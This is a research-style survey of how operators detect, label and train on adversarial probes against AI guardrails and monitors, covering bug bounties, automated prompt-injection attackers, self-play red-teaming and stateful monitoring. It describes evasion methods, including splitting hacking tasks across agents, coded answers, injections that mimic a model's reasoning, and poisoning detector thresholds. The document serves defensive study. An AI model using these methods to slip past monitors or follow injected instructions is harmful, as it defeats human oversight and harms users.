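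This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic had to make later versions far more permissive, so the testers were probing a decision boundary that no product would use. The best reports also relied heavily on weaknesses in the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored well because of their length. Paid testers work towards whatever the programme pays for, so an operator who treats every paid report as a true example of harm will draw the wrong conclusions from some of them.

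Sharma and colleagues describe training their classifiers mainly on synthetic data. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model write examples of each. They varied the examples by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, then added attacks written by a model and harmless text from other sources. They used prompts from the bounty programme to compare versions of the defence, and drew on attacks from internal testing for a separate evaluation set. They left some details out of the paper to protect the system.

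They did not train on the reports directly because, in preliminary experiments, fine-tuning a language model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. They recommended updating the constitution whenever an evaluation exposed a weakness, so that a single probe leads to a rule that can be used to generate many new training examples. They also warned that poor generated attacks can make a classifier worse, and advised first checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

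Further testing led Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) to change the design in the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that attackers could get past the old guardrails by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts or by having the model answer in coded language. They replaced the old system, which judged the output without seeing the request, with a classifier that reads both together, again trained on synthetic data. They also used attacks from internal testing to set the threshold of a classifier that used less compute and screened traffic first.

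Against the old system, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. Against the new classifier, they found 2 in 226,000, or about one in 113,000, although two cases are too few to estimate the rate confidently. The four attacks that worked on every question against the old system took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only such attack on the new classifier took 100 hours. Adversarial NLI and the story filter showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. As a defence improves, each new success takes more human time, just when the operator most needs new attacks to learn from.

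The failed queries still have some value as probes, and Nie and colleagues trained on examples that their model had judged correctly. But the operator already blocks most of the failed queries, so they are less useful for training than confirmed false negatives.

### The attacker behind ChatGPT Atlas

A trained attacker can keep searching for as long as the operator pays for computing time. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes such an attacker for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation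 to the chief executive.

OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The attacker writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the text were on a real page and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to find where the agent treated the injection as suspicious or followed it. It then revises the text and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version.

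OpenAI can see the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't, and it hopes this advantage will help it find attacks before anyone else does. Seeing this reasoning also helps with long attacks, where knowing only whether the attack succeeded would reveal very little. OpenAI reported that its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it had found strategies that did not appear in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

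OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritising attacks that still succeed. It had already released one such version to all Atlas users. Some of the attacks also led to changes outside the model, such as to monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. OpenAI can also use methods observed in real attacks in the same process.

The post shows that the loop found weaknesses and prompted an update, but it gives no measured reduction in attacks, so how much safer the agent became is unclear. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. In an interview for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, argued that automated testing catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place until agents have clearer limits on what they may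 do and whose instructions they follow. His objection applies to anything an operator learns from probes, because a single missed attack could still make an agent send a resignation letter if it can do so without asking the user.

### Training attacker and defender together

An attacker trained against a fixed defence learns that defence's weaknesses, which the next update may remove. In self-play, the operator trains both sides at once, so the attacker always faces the latest defender. The objective has the same min-max form as in adversarial training, but the attacker chooses whole prompts instead of small perturbations.

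In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single language model play both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it. It must make a harmful request less conspicuous while keeping its purpose, and make a benign one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender answers, and other models judge whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

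The defender earns one reward for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. The table sets both rewards to 1 for illustration.

| Rewritten request | Defender's response | Reward for avoiding harm | Reward for correct refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
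| Benign | Gives a harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total, so it gains from false positives as well as false negatives. If every request were harmful, a defender could earn the maximum by refusing everything. When half are benign, that strategy averages only 1, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart earns 2. The attacker also receives a separate reward for preserving the original purpose of each request. Without it, the attacker could turn benign requests into harmful ones, and the split would no longer be even.

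Liu and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game, the defender answers every prompt safely at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The simplified game scores a plain refusal at zero and a harmful answer below zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. However, the theorem defines safety by the judging model's scores, so the guarantee can be wrong where that model is wrong. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

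They tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared them on 14 safety benchmarks. Among models that already had safety training, self-play cut the attack success rate by 95% in the best case.

Self-play can also fail when one side becomes too strong. If the defender wins every time, the attacker gets no reward to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore trains the attacker alone first, through a graded series of tasks, before letting the defender learn too.

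### When the attacker settles on a few tricks

Reinforcement learning rewards any attack that works, so an attacker that finds one reliable trick has little incentive to find others. The defender then gets thousands of versions of the same attack. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, its prompts drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, regardless of the request it started from. When they trained the defender too, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by similarity in meaning.

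*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play on a much larger scale, with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies even though the defender was learning too. Liu and colleagues may have avoided this because their attacker had to stay close to the request it was given, which forces some variety.

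Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a group of defenders with different strengths. One step of training runs as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering text that an outsider could not reach. The attacker earns nothing for these.
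4. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. Training then updates both.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether variety among defenders helped by training an early attacker against nine fixed models. They then took the attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. In smaller experiments on conflicting instructions, models trained against a self-play attacker also became more robust than models trained against a fixed attacker.

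OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole data sets and all of agentic coding for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. On an especially difficult kind of attack, where the inserted text imitates the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

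These are OpenAI's own results, and the two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red. The company also used GPT-Red to produce the training attacks and to run many of the tests, so those scores would not reveal a weakness that GPT-Red's attacks don't target. Attacks written by people provide a partial check. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a data set from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, and the one apparent success was a grading error. But people had written those attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

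*Lessons from Defending Gemini against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues group it with earlier projects that prompted an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings.

### How people and models compare as attackers

The same competition allowed a fairly direct comparison between human and automated attackers. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks from its scenarios and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human competitors even when it had no access to the defender, and better once it could test its attacks. GPT-Red did better still. For an operator who already knows where an attacker could insert text and what the attacker would want, a trained model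 is now probably a more productive source of attacks than human testers.

Attacks that succeed in simulation can also work on a real system. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent that takes orders and sets prices through a chat service. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

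Automated attackers exploit flawed grading much as the bounty hunters did. In one training task, the defender had instructions never to use certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases like this. Training on such a "success" would teach the defence to refuse ordinary translation requests, so somebody still has to inspect a sample of what the attacker finds.

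Human testers still have an advantage in choosing what to attack. GPT-Red works on the goals and insertion points that its designers supply, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content.

The most effective attackers may be experts who use automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report that bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of Anthropic's guardrails without finding a jailbreak that drew full answers to every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools.

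## Detecting probing in live traffic

Before anyone can label real attackers' probes or train on them, the operator has to find them among everyone else's requests.

### Why single queries look harmless

A defence that judges each query separately can easily miss probing, because a probe can be harmless. A score near the threshold isn't suspicious in itself, since many legitimate messages get borderline scores. In the ten-query search for a spam filter's threshold, only the sequence of messages revealed the attacker.

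Attackers can also divide a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent against thirty targets. A separate program split the operation into small tasks, such as mapping a system or checking credentials, and Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from different sessions. Brown and colleagues built a similar attack to test an ordinary monitor. A supervising model held the goal and gave the pieces, worded as routine engineering work, to agents that were never shown the whole task. The monitor, a language model that read each agent's transcript separately, caught this attack about 20% of the time. At similar false positive rates, it caught nearly every attack that kept all the pieces in one conversation.

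Monitoring a whole conversation may still miss attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of defences for locally run models, found that a monitor that added up evidence over a conversation failed to flag 87.9% of successful jailbreaks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that automated probing of strong safeguards raised many flags along the way, which suggests that operators should monitor queries in batches as well as individually.

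Stateful detectors differ mainly in how they measure similarity between queries and in whether they keep a separate history for each account or a single history for all accounts.

### Distance to earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first detector to use the history of queries against evasion. They protected a CIFAR-10 image classifier from attackers who see only the class it assigns to each picture. These attackers cannot compute a gradient, so they estimate one by submitting many slightly different versions of the same picture. The detector handles each query as follows:

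1. An encoder, which is a small neural network, converts the picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and to a rotated, cropped or brightened copy.
2. The detector measures the distance from this list to every list in the account's history and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query. The operator then cancels the account and clears its history.
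4. Otherwise, the list joins the history and the classifier answers as usual.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures, submitted in random order, would raise a false alarm. Averaging over more neighbours allowed a looser threshold, which is harder to evade, but delayed the first possible detection. The benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours. Attack queries were easy to distinguish. In a version of the detector that compared raw pixels, the threshold was 5.07, while one standard attack sent queries about 0.03 apart.

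That attack needed 325,200 queries on average to produce one misclassified picture and set off 6,377 detections on the way. A more efficient attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries before each detection.

An attacker loses an account with each detection, so Chen and colleagues measured the strength of the defence in accounts. They also tested attackers who disguise every picture before sending it. The most successful disguise still set off 97 detections per successful attack, but only 12 when the detector compared raw pixels instead of the encoder's output. Losing 97 accounts is probably a serious obstacle if every account needs its own credit card, but probably not if an email address is enough.

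The detector cannot catch an attacker who develops the attack on their own model and submits only the finished picture. It also doesn't stop anyone from exploiting the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The classifier got 8% of clean pictures wrong, so an attacker who would accept any misclassified picture would need to try only about 13 on average.

### Matching fragments across accounts

An attacker with many accounts gains nothing by switching between them if the operator keeps a single history for everyone. A detector then has to compare each query with a very large number of earlier ones, so it needs a quick method. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, adapted one that others had used to find plagiarised text and repeated spam. It reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

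1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs.
3. Combine each run with a secret random value and apply a hash function, which turns it into a number that nobody can practically convert back.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
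5. Flag the picture if more than 25 of the 50 match any one fingerprint in the history.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 numbers, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same. Two unrelated pictures share very few numbers. The secret value prevents attackers from calculating which pixels they need to change.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks against image classifiers on four datasets, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On average, detection took between 2 and 7 queries for four of the attacks and between 19 and 48 for the fifth, which starts from a picture of a different class and changes it gradually. The false positive rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%.

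On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged between 69% and nearly 100% of an attack's queries, depending on the attack. The detector of Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2%, as expected, since it clears its history and starts counting to 50 again after every detection. When the operator refused flagged queries and the attacker continued from another account, at least 78% of attacks still succeeded against the older detector, but none succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. Refusing single queries also harms ordinary users less, because a false alarm makes them lose one answer instead of their account.

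Blacklight's operator clears the history periodically, for example once a day, to save storage. A patient attacker could stop after each refusal and continue after the next reset. In tests on CIFAR-10, the fastest attack would have needed 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day.

These results made similarity-based detectors look better than they are. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers who adapt to these detectors can defeat them almost every time.

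Similarity is also a weaker signal outside image classification. A program either calls a function or doesn't, so someone disguising malware can't make the tiny adjustments that reveal an attack on images. Attackers often transplant features from harmless programs instead. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) found that detectors relying on similarity or on unusual inputs alone were much less effective for malware. Its own detector pools every user's queries and calculates several scores, including the distances between queries, the features they share and how well they fit the usual pattern. A trained model combines the scores into one decision. Rashid and Such report that this cut the rate of successful evasion by more than 80% on both Android and Windows malware.

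### Using the defence's own outputs

The operator can also look at how the defence responded to each query, for example by simply counting how many of an account's queries fall close to the decision boundary. For an image classifier, these are pictures whose two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, and for a spam filter they are messages that score near the threshold. Someone mapping the boundary sends many more of these queries than an ordinary user, who sends only a few.

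Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out two weaknesses in counting queries. An attacker can split the queries among several accounts to keep each count low, and an attacker who can place queries near the boundary is probably already close to a successful evasion.

Lee and colleagues use the outputs for a different purpose, to avoid false alarms from harmless but repetitive traffic. A security camera may submit thousands of nearly identical pictures, which Blacklight cannot tell from an attack. Unlike the camera, an attacker chooses each new picture based on the classifier's last answer, so the outputs during an attack tend to drift in a consistent direction. The probability of the original class might go from 0.90 to 0.86, 0.83 and 0.79 during an attack, while for the camera it might go from 0.90 to 0.88,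 0.91 and 0.89.

The detector first groups similar queries by matching fragments, with a lenient threshold and extra randomness to make evasion harder. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the class the model assigned to the first query and lists the probability the model gave that class for each query in order. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. The detector treats the group as an attack if random variation would produce that much correlation less than 2.5% of the time.

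In one experiment, the new detector raised no alarms on sequences of 50 similar but harmless pictures, including successive camera stills, while Blacklight flagged all of them. In another, Lee and colleagues hid attacks in a larger stream of ImageNet pictures and camera stills. With Blacklight's default settings, 42% of the queries it flagged were not part of an attack, compared with 6% for the new detector. Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but lowered the share of attack queries it found from 91% to 54%.

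The stream experiment was easier than real traffic in one respect, because Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills, which would have removed any gradual change between them. The experiment with successive stills is more convincing, but a camera pointed at a sunset would presumably also produce drifting outputs, which a detector of this kind could mistake for an attack.

### Clustering requests by meaning

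Pieces of a hacking task may have few words in common, so matching fragments of text would not bring them together. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups requests by meaning, across all accounts, as they arrive. It uses embeddings of whole transcripts, which are lists of numbers that place texts with related meanings close together. Each group, or cluster, has a centre that represents the average of its members. A new request goes through these steps:

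1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a list of numbers.
3. The system compares this list with the centre of every cluster and finds the closest.
4. If even the closest centre is too far away, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one and shifts its centre slightly.
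5. The cluster stores the request and its score, leaving out duplicates.
6. The system checks whether the request needs a closer look. It does if its own score is high, or if the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from other sessions.
7. If so, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and decides whether to allow it. All other requests go through.

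The system adds up each cluster's highest suspicion scores and compares the total with a threshold to decide whether the cluster needs review. Several requests that would each pass on their own can therefore trigger a review together. Comparing requests with cluster centres takes much less time than comparing them with every earlier transcript. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than under an ordinary monitor, because so few of them reached the second model.

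In the experiments, the distributed attack consisted of attempts to solve puzzles from hacking competitions, which stood in for real break-ins. Brown and colleagues hid the attack transcripts among harmless ones from coding and web-browsing agents, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
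|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The clustering monitor did better in every comparison. Brown and colleagues report that it caught attacks about 30% earlier, but that its advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table shows that with ten benign conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught up to 87% of attacks while refusing about 3% of benign conversations. With a hundred, it had to refuse 4.3% to catch 85%. A large public service would have far more than a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one, so Brown and colleagues suggest that operators first filter their traffic to lower the ratio.

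Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and how it assigned requests to clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They found two weaknesses. Renaming files or describing a task in different words could spread an attack across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The monitor also stored ambiguous requests for too long, so old evidence kept causing false alarms.

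Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with a set of related clusters instead of one. They also removed duplicates from each cluster and passed only its most suspicious entries to the second model. Their results for the final monitor reflect these changes.

In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to do. People working on a jailbreak try many versions of it, often from different accounts, and the versions end up in the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material from other sessions accumulated. A longer history within a single conversation helped only up to a point. The monitor even caught 82% of the sessions in which the testers tried to mislead the second model with false evidence. Brown and colleagues still expect that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can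 complete part of a task.

### When probing is rare

When few accounts are probing, a detector with a false positive rate of only 0.1% can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are probing, and the detector catches 90% of those. It raises 90 true alarms, while the other 999,900 accounts produce about 1,000 false ones. The detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are really probing, is therefore 90 out of about 1,090, or about 8%.

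In general, if a share *p* of accounts is probing, the detector catches a share *r* of them, and its false positive rate is *f*, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Catching more of the attackers would barely improve precision. If the detector found all 100, precision at a false positive rate of 0.1% would rise only from 8% to 9%. To improve it further, the operator has to reduce false alarms. If the operator treated every account flagged at that rate as an attacker and trained on it, most of the training data would come from ordinary users.

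Operators also have to check whether a published false-alarm rate is per query or per conversation. Chen and colleagues chose a rate of 0.1% per query. If false alarms occurred independently, a user who sent 1,000 ordinary queries would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Brown and colleagues counted benign conversations. At their rate of 4.3%, a million benign conversations would produce 43,000 refusals.

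A second, more careful check can make a lightweight detector useful. Suppose it clears nine out of ten false alarms and keeps every true one. The 1,000 false alarms in the example fall to 100, precision rises from 8% to 47%, and only the 1,090 flagged accounts need the more resource-intensive check. The output test of Lee and colleagues and the second language model in the clustering monitor both work this way. The improvement depends on the second check avoiding the first one's mistakes, which is hard to ensure when harmless users behave like attackers.

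### When ordinary users act together

Many harmless users coordinate without meaning to. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, argues that this limits any detector that looks for suspicious groups, because an attack has to look more unusual than any harmless group active at the same time to be noticed.

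Khilar studied model copying, not evasion. The attackers query a model through many accounts and train their own model on its answers. They hide any connection between the accounts, such as shared payment details, so the operator has only the queries as evidence.

The limit is strictest when ordinary users sometimes behave exactly like the attackers. Suppose a harmless group behaves this way in one week out of ten, and the operator will accept a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks without an attack. Flagging every such group would raise false alarms in 10% of weeks, so the detector can flag at most one in ten of them, and therefore at most one in ten identical attacks. To catch more, the operator would need other evidence that distinguishes the two groups, because a better algorithm using the same data would not help.

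If the attackers' behaviour differs even slightly, evidence can build up over time. Each week, the operator can calculate how much more likely that week's data would be with an attack under way than without one. A sequential test adds up the logarithms of these ratios and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. If an attack adds D to the total in an average week, and α is the probability of a false alarm that the operator will accept, the best such test takes about this long:

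ln(1/α) / D weeks

With α = 0.01 and D = 0.5 per week, detection takes about ln(100)/0.5 ≈ 9.2 weeks. If attackers imitate ordinary users well enough to halve D, detection takes twice as long, about 18.4 weeks. These are rough estimates because the formula assumes that the attack continues throughout and that the weeks are statistically independent.

Khilar tested several detectors on a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, treating each internet address as an account. After developing the detectors on earlier data and fixing every setting, Khilar ran them once on 17 later weeks. The detectors summarise the topics each account asks about, compare them with the previous four weeks of traffic, and look for accounts whose interests have shifted together. The table shows how often three of them detected 50 cooperating accounts in a given week. All three raised false alarms in just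 under 2% of cases, against a target of 1%.

| What the attackers sent | Most robust detector | Two other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a mathematics data set | 100% | 86% and 97% |
| Half such questions, half ordinary prompts | 57% | 0% and 0% |
| Real users' prompts, with more on useful topics | 4% | 0% and 0% |

In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of these attacks. The most robust detector compares only the direction in which each account's interests have moved, not the distance. Adding ordinary prompts reduces the distance but doesn't change the direction. In other versions of the test, this detector caught between 50% and 96% of attacks padded with ordinary prompts.

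The attackers were unrealistically easy to find, however, because they made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector could keep false alarms near the target and still catch many attacks. Fifty attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%, and the 100 probing accounts in the base-rate example were only 0.01%. Khilar calls the result for realistic shares negative. The method worked better as a supplement to other evidence. When the operator already knew 30% of the attackers' accounts, looking for similar behaviour identified nearly all the rest, although this test used thresholds that a real operator could not have set in advance.

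The detectors also learn what is normal from recent traffic, so attackers can poison the detector instead of the defence. Khilar had the attackers start with a few queries and slowly send more over the weeks used to set the detectors' thresholds. The most robust detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two detectors' rates fell from 80% to 2% and from 89% to zero. Each threshold was the 99th percentile of past weekly scores, so once the attack affected more than 1% of the history, its own scores determined the threshold. Khilar advises operators to keep a fixed copy of older reference data and to investigate when thresholds drift.

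An alarm is only a reason to investigate. In about 80% of the development weeks, one detector flagged harmless teams that were testing the model on a set of mathematics questions from 3 or 10 accounts. It flagged real copying just as often. Some attackers have also forwarded real customers' requests, which may make their traffic impossible to tell from anyone else's. Khilar did not simulate this case.

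The argument about coordinated users doesn't depend on the attackers' goal, so it should apply to evasion too, but the detection rates may differ. Queries sent to find a weakness in a guardrail have to come close to its decision boundary, which gives the operator a clue that copying does not. But copying a model takes thousands of queries over weeks or months, while a search as short as the ten-query example would be over long before a weekly monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

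## Deciding what a detected probe should teach

When an alarm goes off, the operator knows that someone is probably probing, but not whether the defence made the right decision about any particular request. A person or an automated system still has to label the probe before the operator can train on it.

### What a probe can turn out to be

| What the probe turns out to be | Label for training | What else the operator can do |
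|---|---|---|
| A harmful request that the defence allowed | Harmful | Search for related requests |
| A harmless request that the defence blocked | Benign | Check whether similar users lost service |
| An attacker's harmless test | Benign | Keep it as evidence about the account |
| A researcher's harmful test | Harmful | Leave the account open |
| A request that the policy doesn't settle | None yet | Ask whoever writes the policy to decide |

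A request should be labelled according to what it asks for, even if who sent it and why affect how the operator treats the account. A spammer who wants to know whether a filter reacts to the word "pharmacy" might send a message about a pharmacy's opening hours. That message is benign, and a filter trained to classify it as spam would start blocking messages from real pharmacies. The operator can still count it as a reason to close the spammer's account.

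A researcher's test may be worded exactly like a real attack, so the defence should learn to block it even though the researcher is no threat. Operators don't always separate the question of whether to block a query from the question of whether its sender is a threat. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether other models' answers are harmful, left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries to them often led to account suspensions.

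Unclear policies can distort error rates as well as training data. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* keeps customer-facing agents to their intended tasks. Its test set includes 180 messages that attach a forbidden request to a legitimate one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send data elsewhere. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Its false positive rate on the whole test is 17.1% if the correct label for these messages is "allow", and 3.6% if it is "block". The guardrail's decisions are the same in both cases, so the correct rate depends on what the policy is decided to be.

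Labelling every message from a flagged user as harmful would mislabel requests from the many ordinary users whom a detector flags by mistake, as well as the harmless messages that real attackers send for comparison.

The shortcut can also teach a defence to recognise the style of an attack instead of its purpose. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a guardrail made by the Chinese company Sangfor that caught 97.4% of harmful requests framed as role-play, but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Sangfor retrained it on harmful and harmless requests written in the same style. The new version caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

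Language models may learn the same bad habit. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the eight models tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak versions of harmful questions than to the plain versions. These models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for, but grading errors could also explain the result.

### Where labels come from

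Operators have four main sources of labels:

| Source | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | High | Hours to weeks | Inconsistent labels on borderline cases |
| A slower, stronger model | One extra model call per case | Seconds to hours | Mistakes that it shares with the guardrail |
| Harm in the protected model's output | One check per answer | Seconds after the answer | False alarms on sensitive topics, and no label for blocked requests |
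| The classifier itself | Almost nothing | None | Repetition of its own mistakes |

Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat, labelling examples by hand, retraining the guardrail, inspecting its failures and starting again. Now they spend about two hours confirming that a threat is real and assembling at least 30 examples, and language models produce and check the rest of the training data. A complete update takes 16 to 24 hours. People still make the decision that all later labels depend on, but only once per threat instead of once per example.

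Human labels can be fairly consistent when the instructions are clear. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, paid labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz before rating answers on a five-point scale, from outright refusal to full compliance. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

A guardrail has to decide while the user waits, but a model that labels stored traffic can take longer. Uber's guardrail aims to answer nine out of ten requests within a tenth of a second. A stronger model later judges samples of the same traffic without seeing the guardrail's decisions, so it can't copy them. Independent reviewers then examine the cases where the two models disagree, and Uber counts a disagreement as an error only once they have confirmed it. They also examine a sample of the cases where the models agree, because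 both may have made the same mistake.

Checking the protected model's output for harm avoids guessing what a request would have led to. But automated judges often flag safe answers as harmful. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that process speech, compared a language-model judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues also found that automated judges flagged too many safe answers, and *MultiBreak* (2026) reports the same of Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail.

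Attacks can make the judges much less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 answers to direct and disguised harmful requests, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. This test was unusually hard because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in it, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary traffic. But an operator who trains on whatever a judge flags will be training on this kind of selection.

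Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because for some requests the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Attackers can also influence a judge through the answer it reads. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to an answer, such as to its style, could raise a judge's false negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points. Attacks aimed at the judge made some judges pass every harmful answer.

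### Ten months of self-labelling

Self-labelling means retraining a classifier on labels it assigned itself. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that this can work almost perfectly when attacks change slowly.

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023. The benign queries came from real chatbot conversations. The jailbreaks were reusable templates, each combined with a different harmful question. About 3,000 of them came from a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes. The other 900 came mostly from online forums. An earlier collection had listed 2,674 forum prompts as jailbreaks, but only about a third fitted their definition. Many of the others failed it because they worked for only one request.

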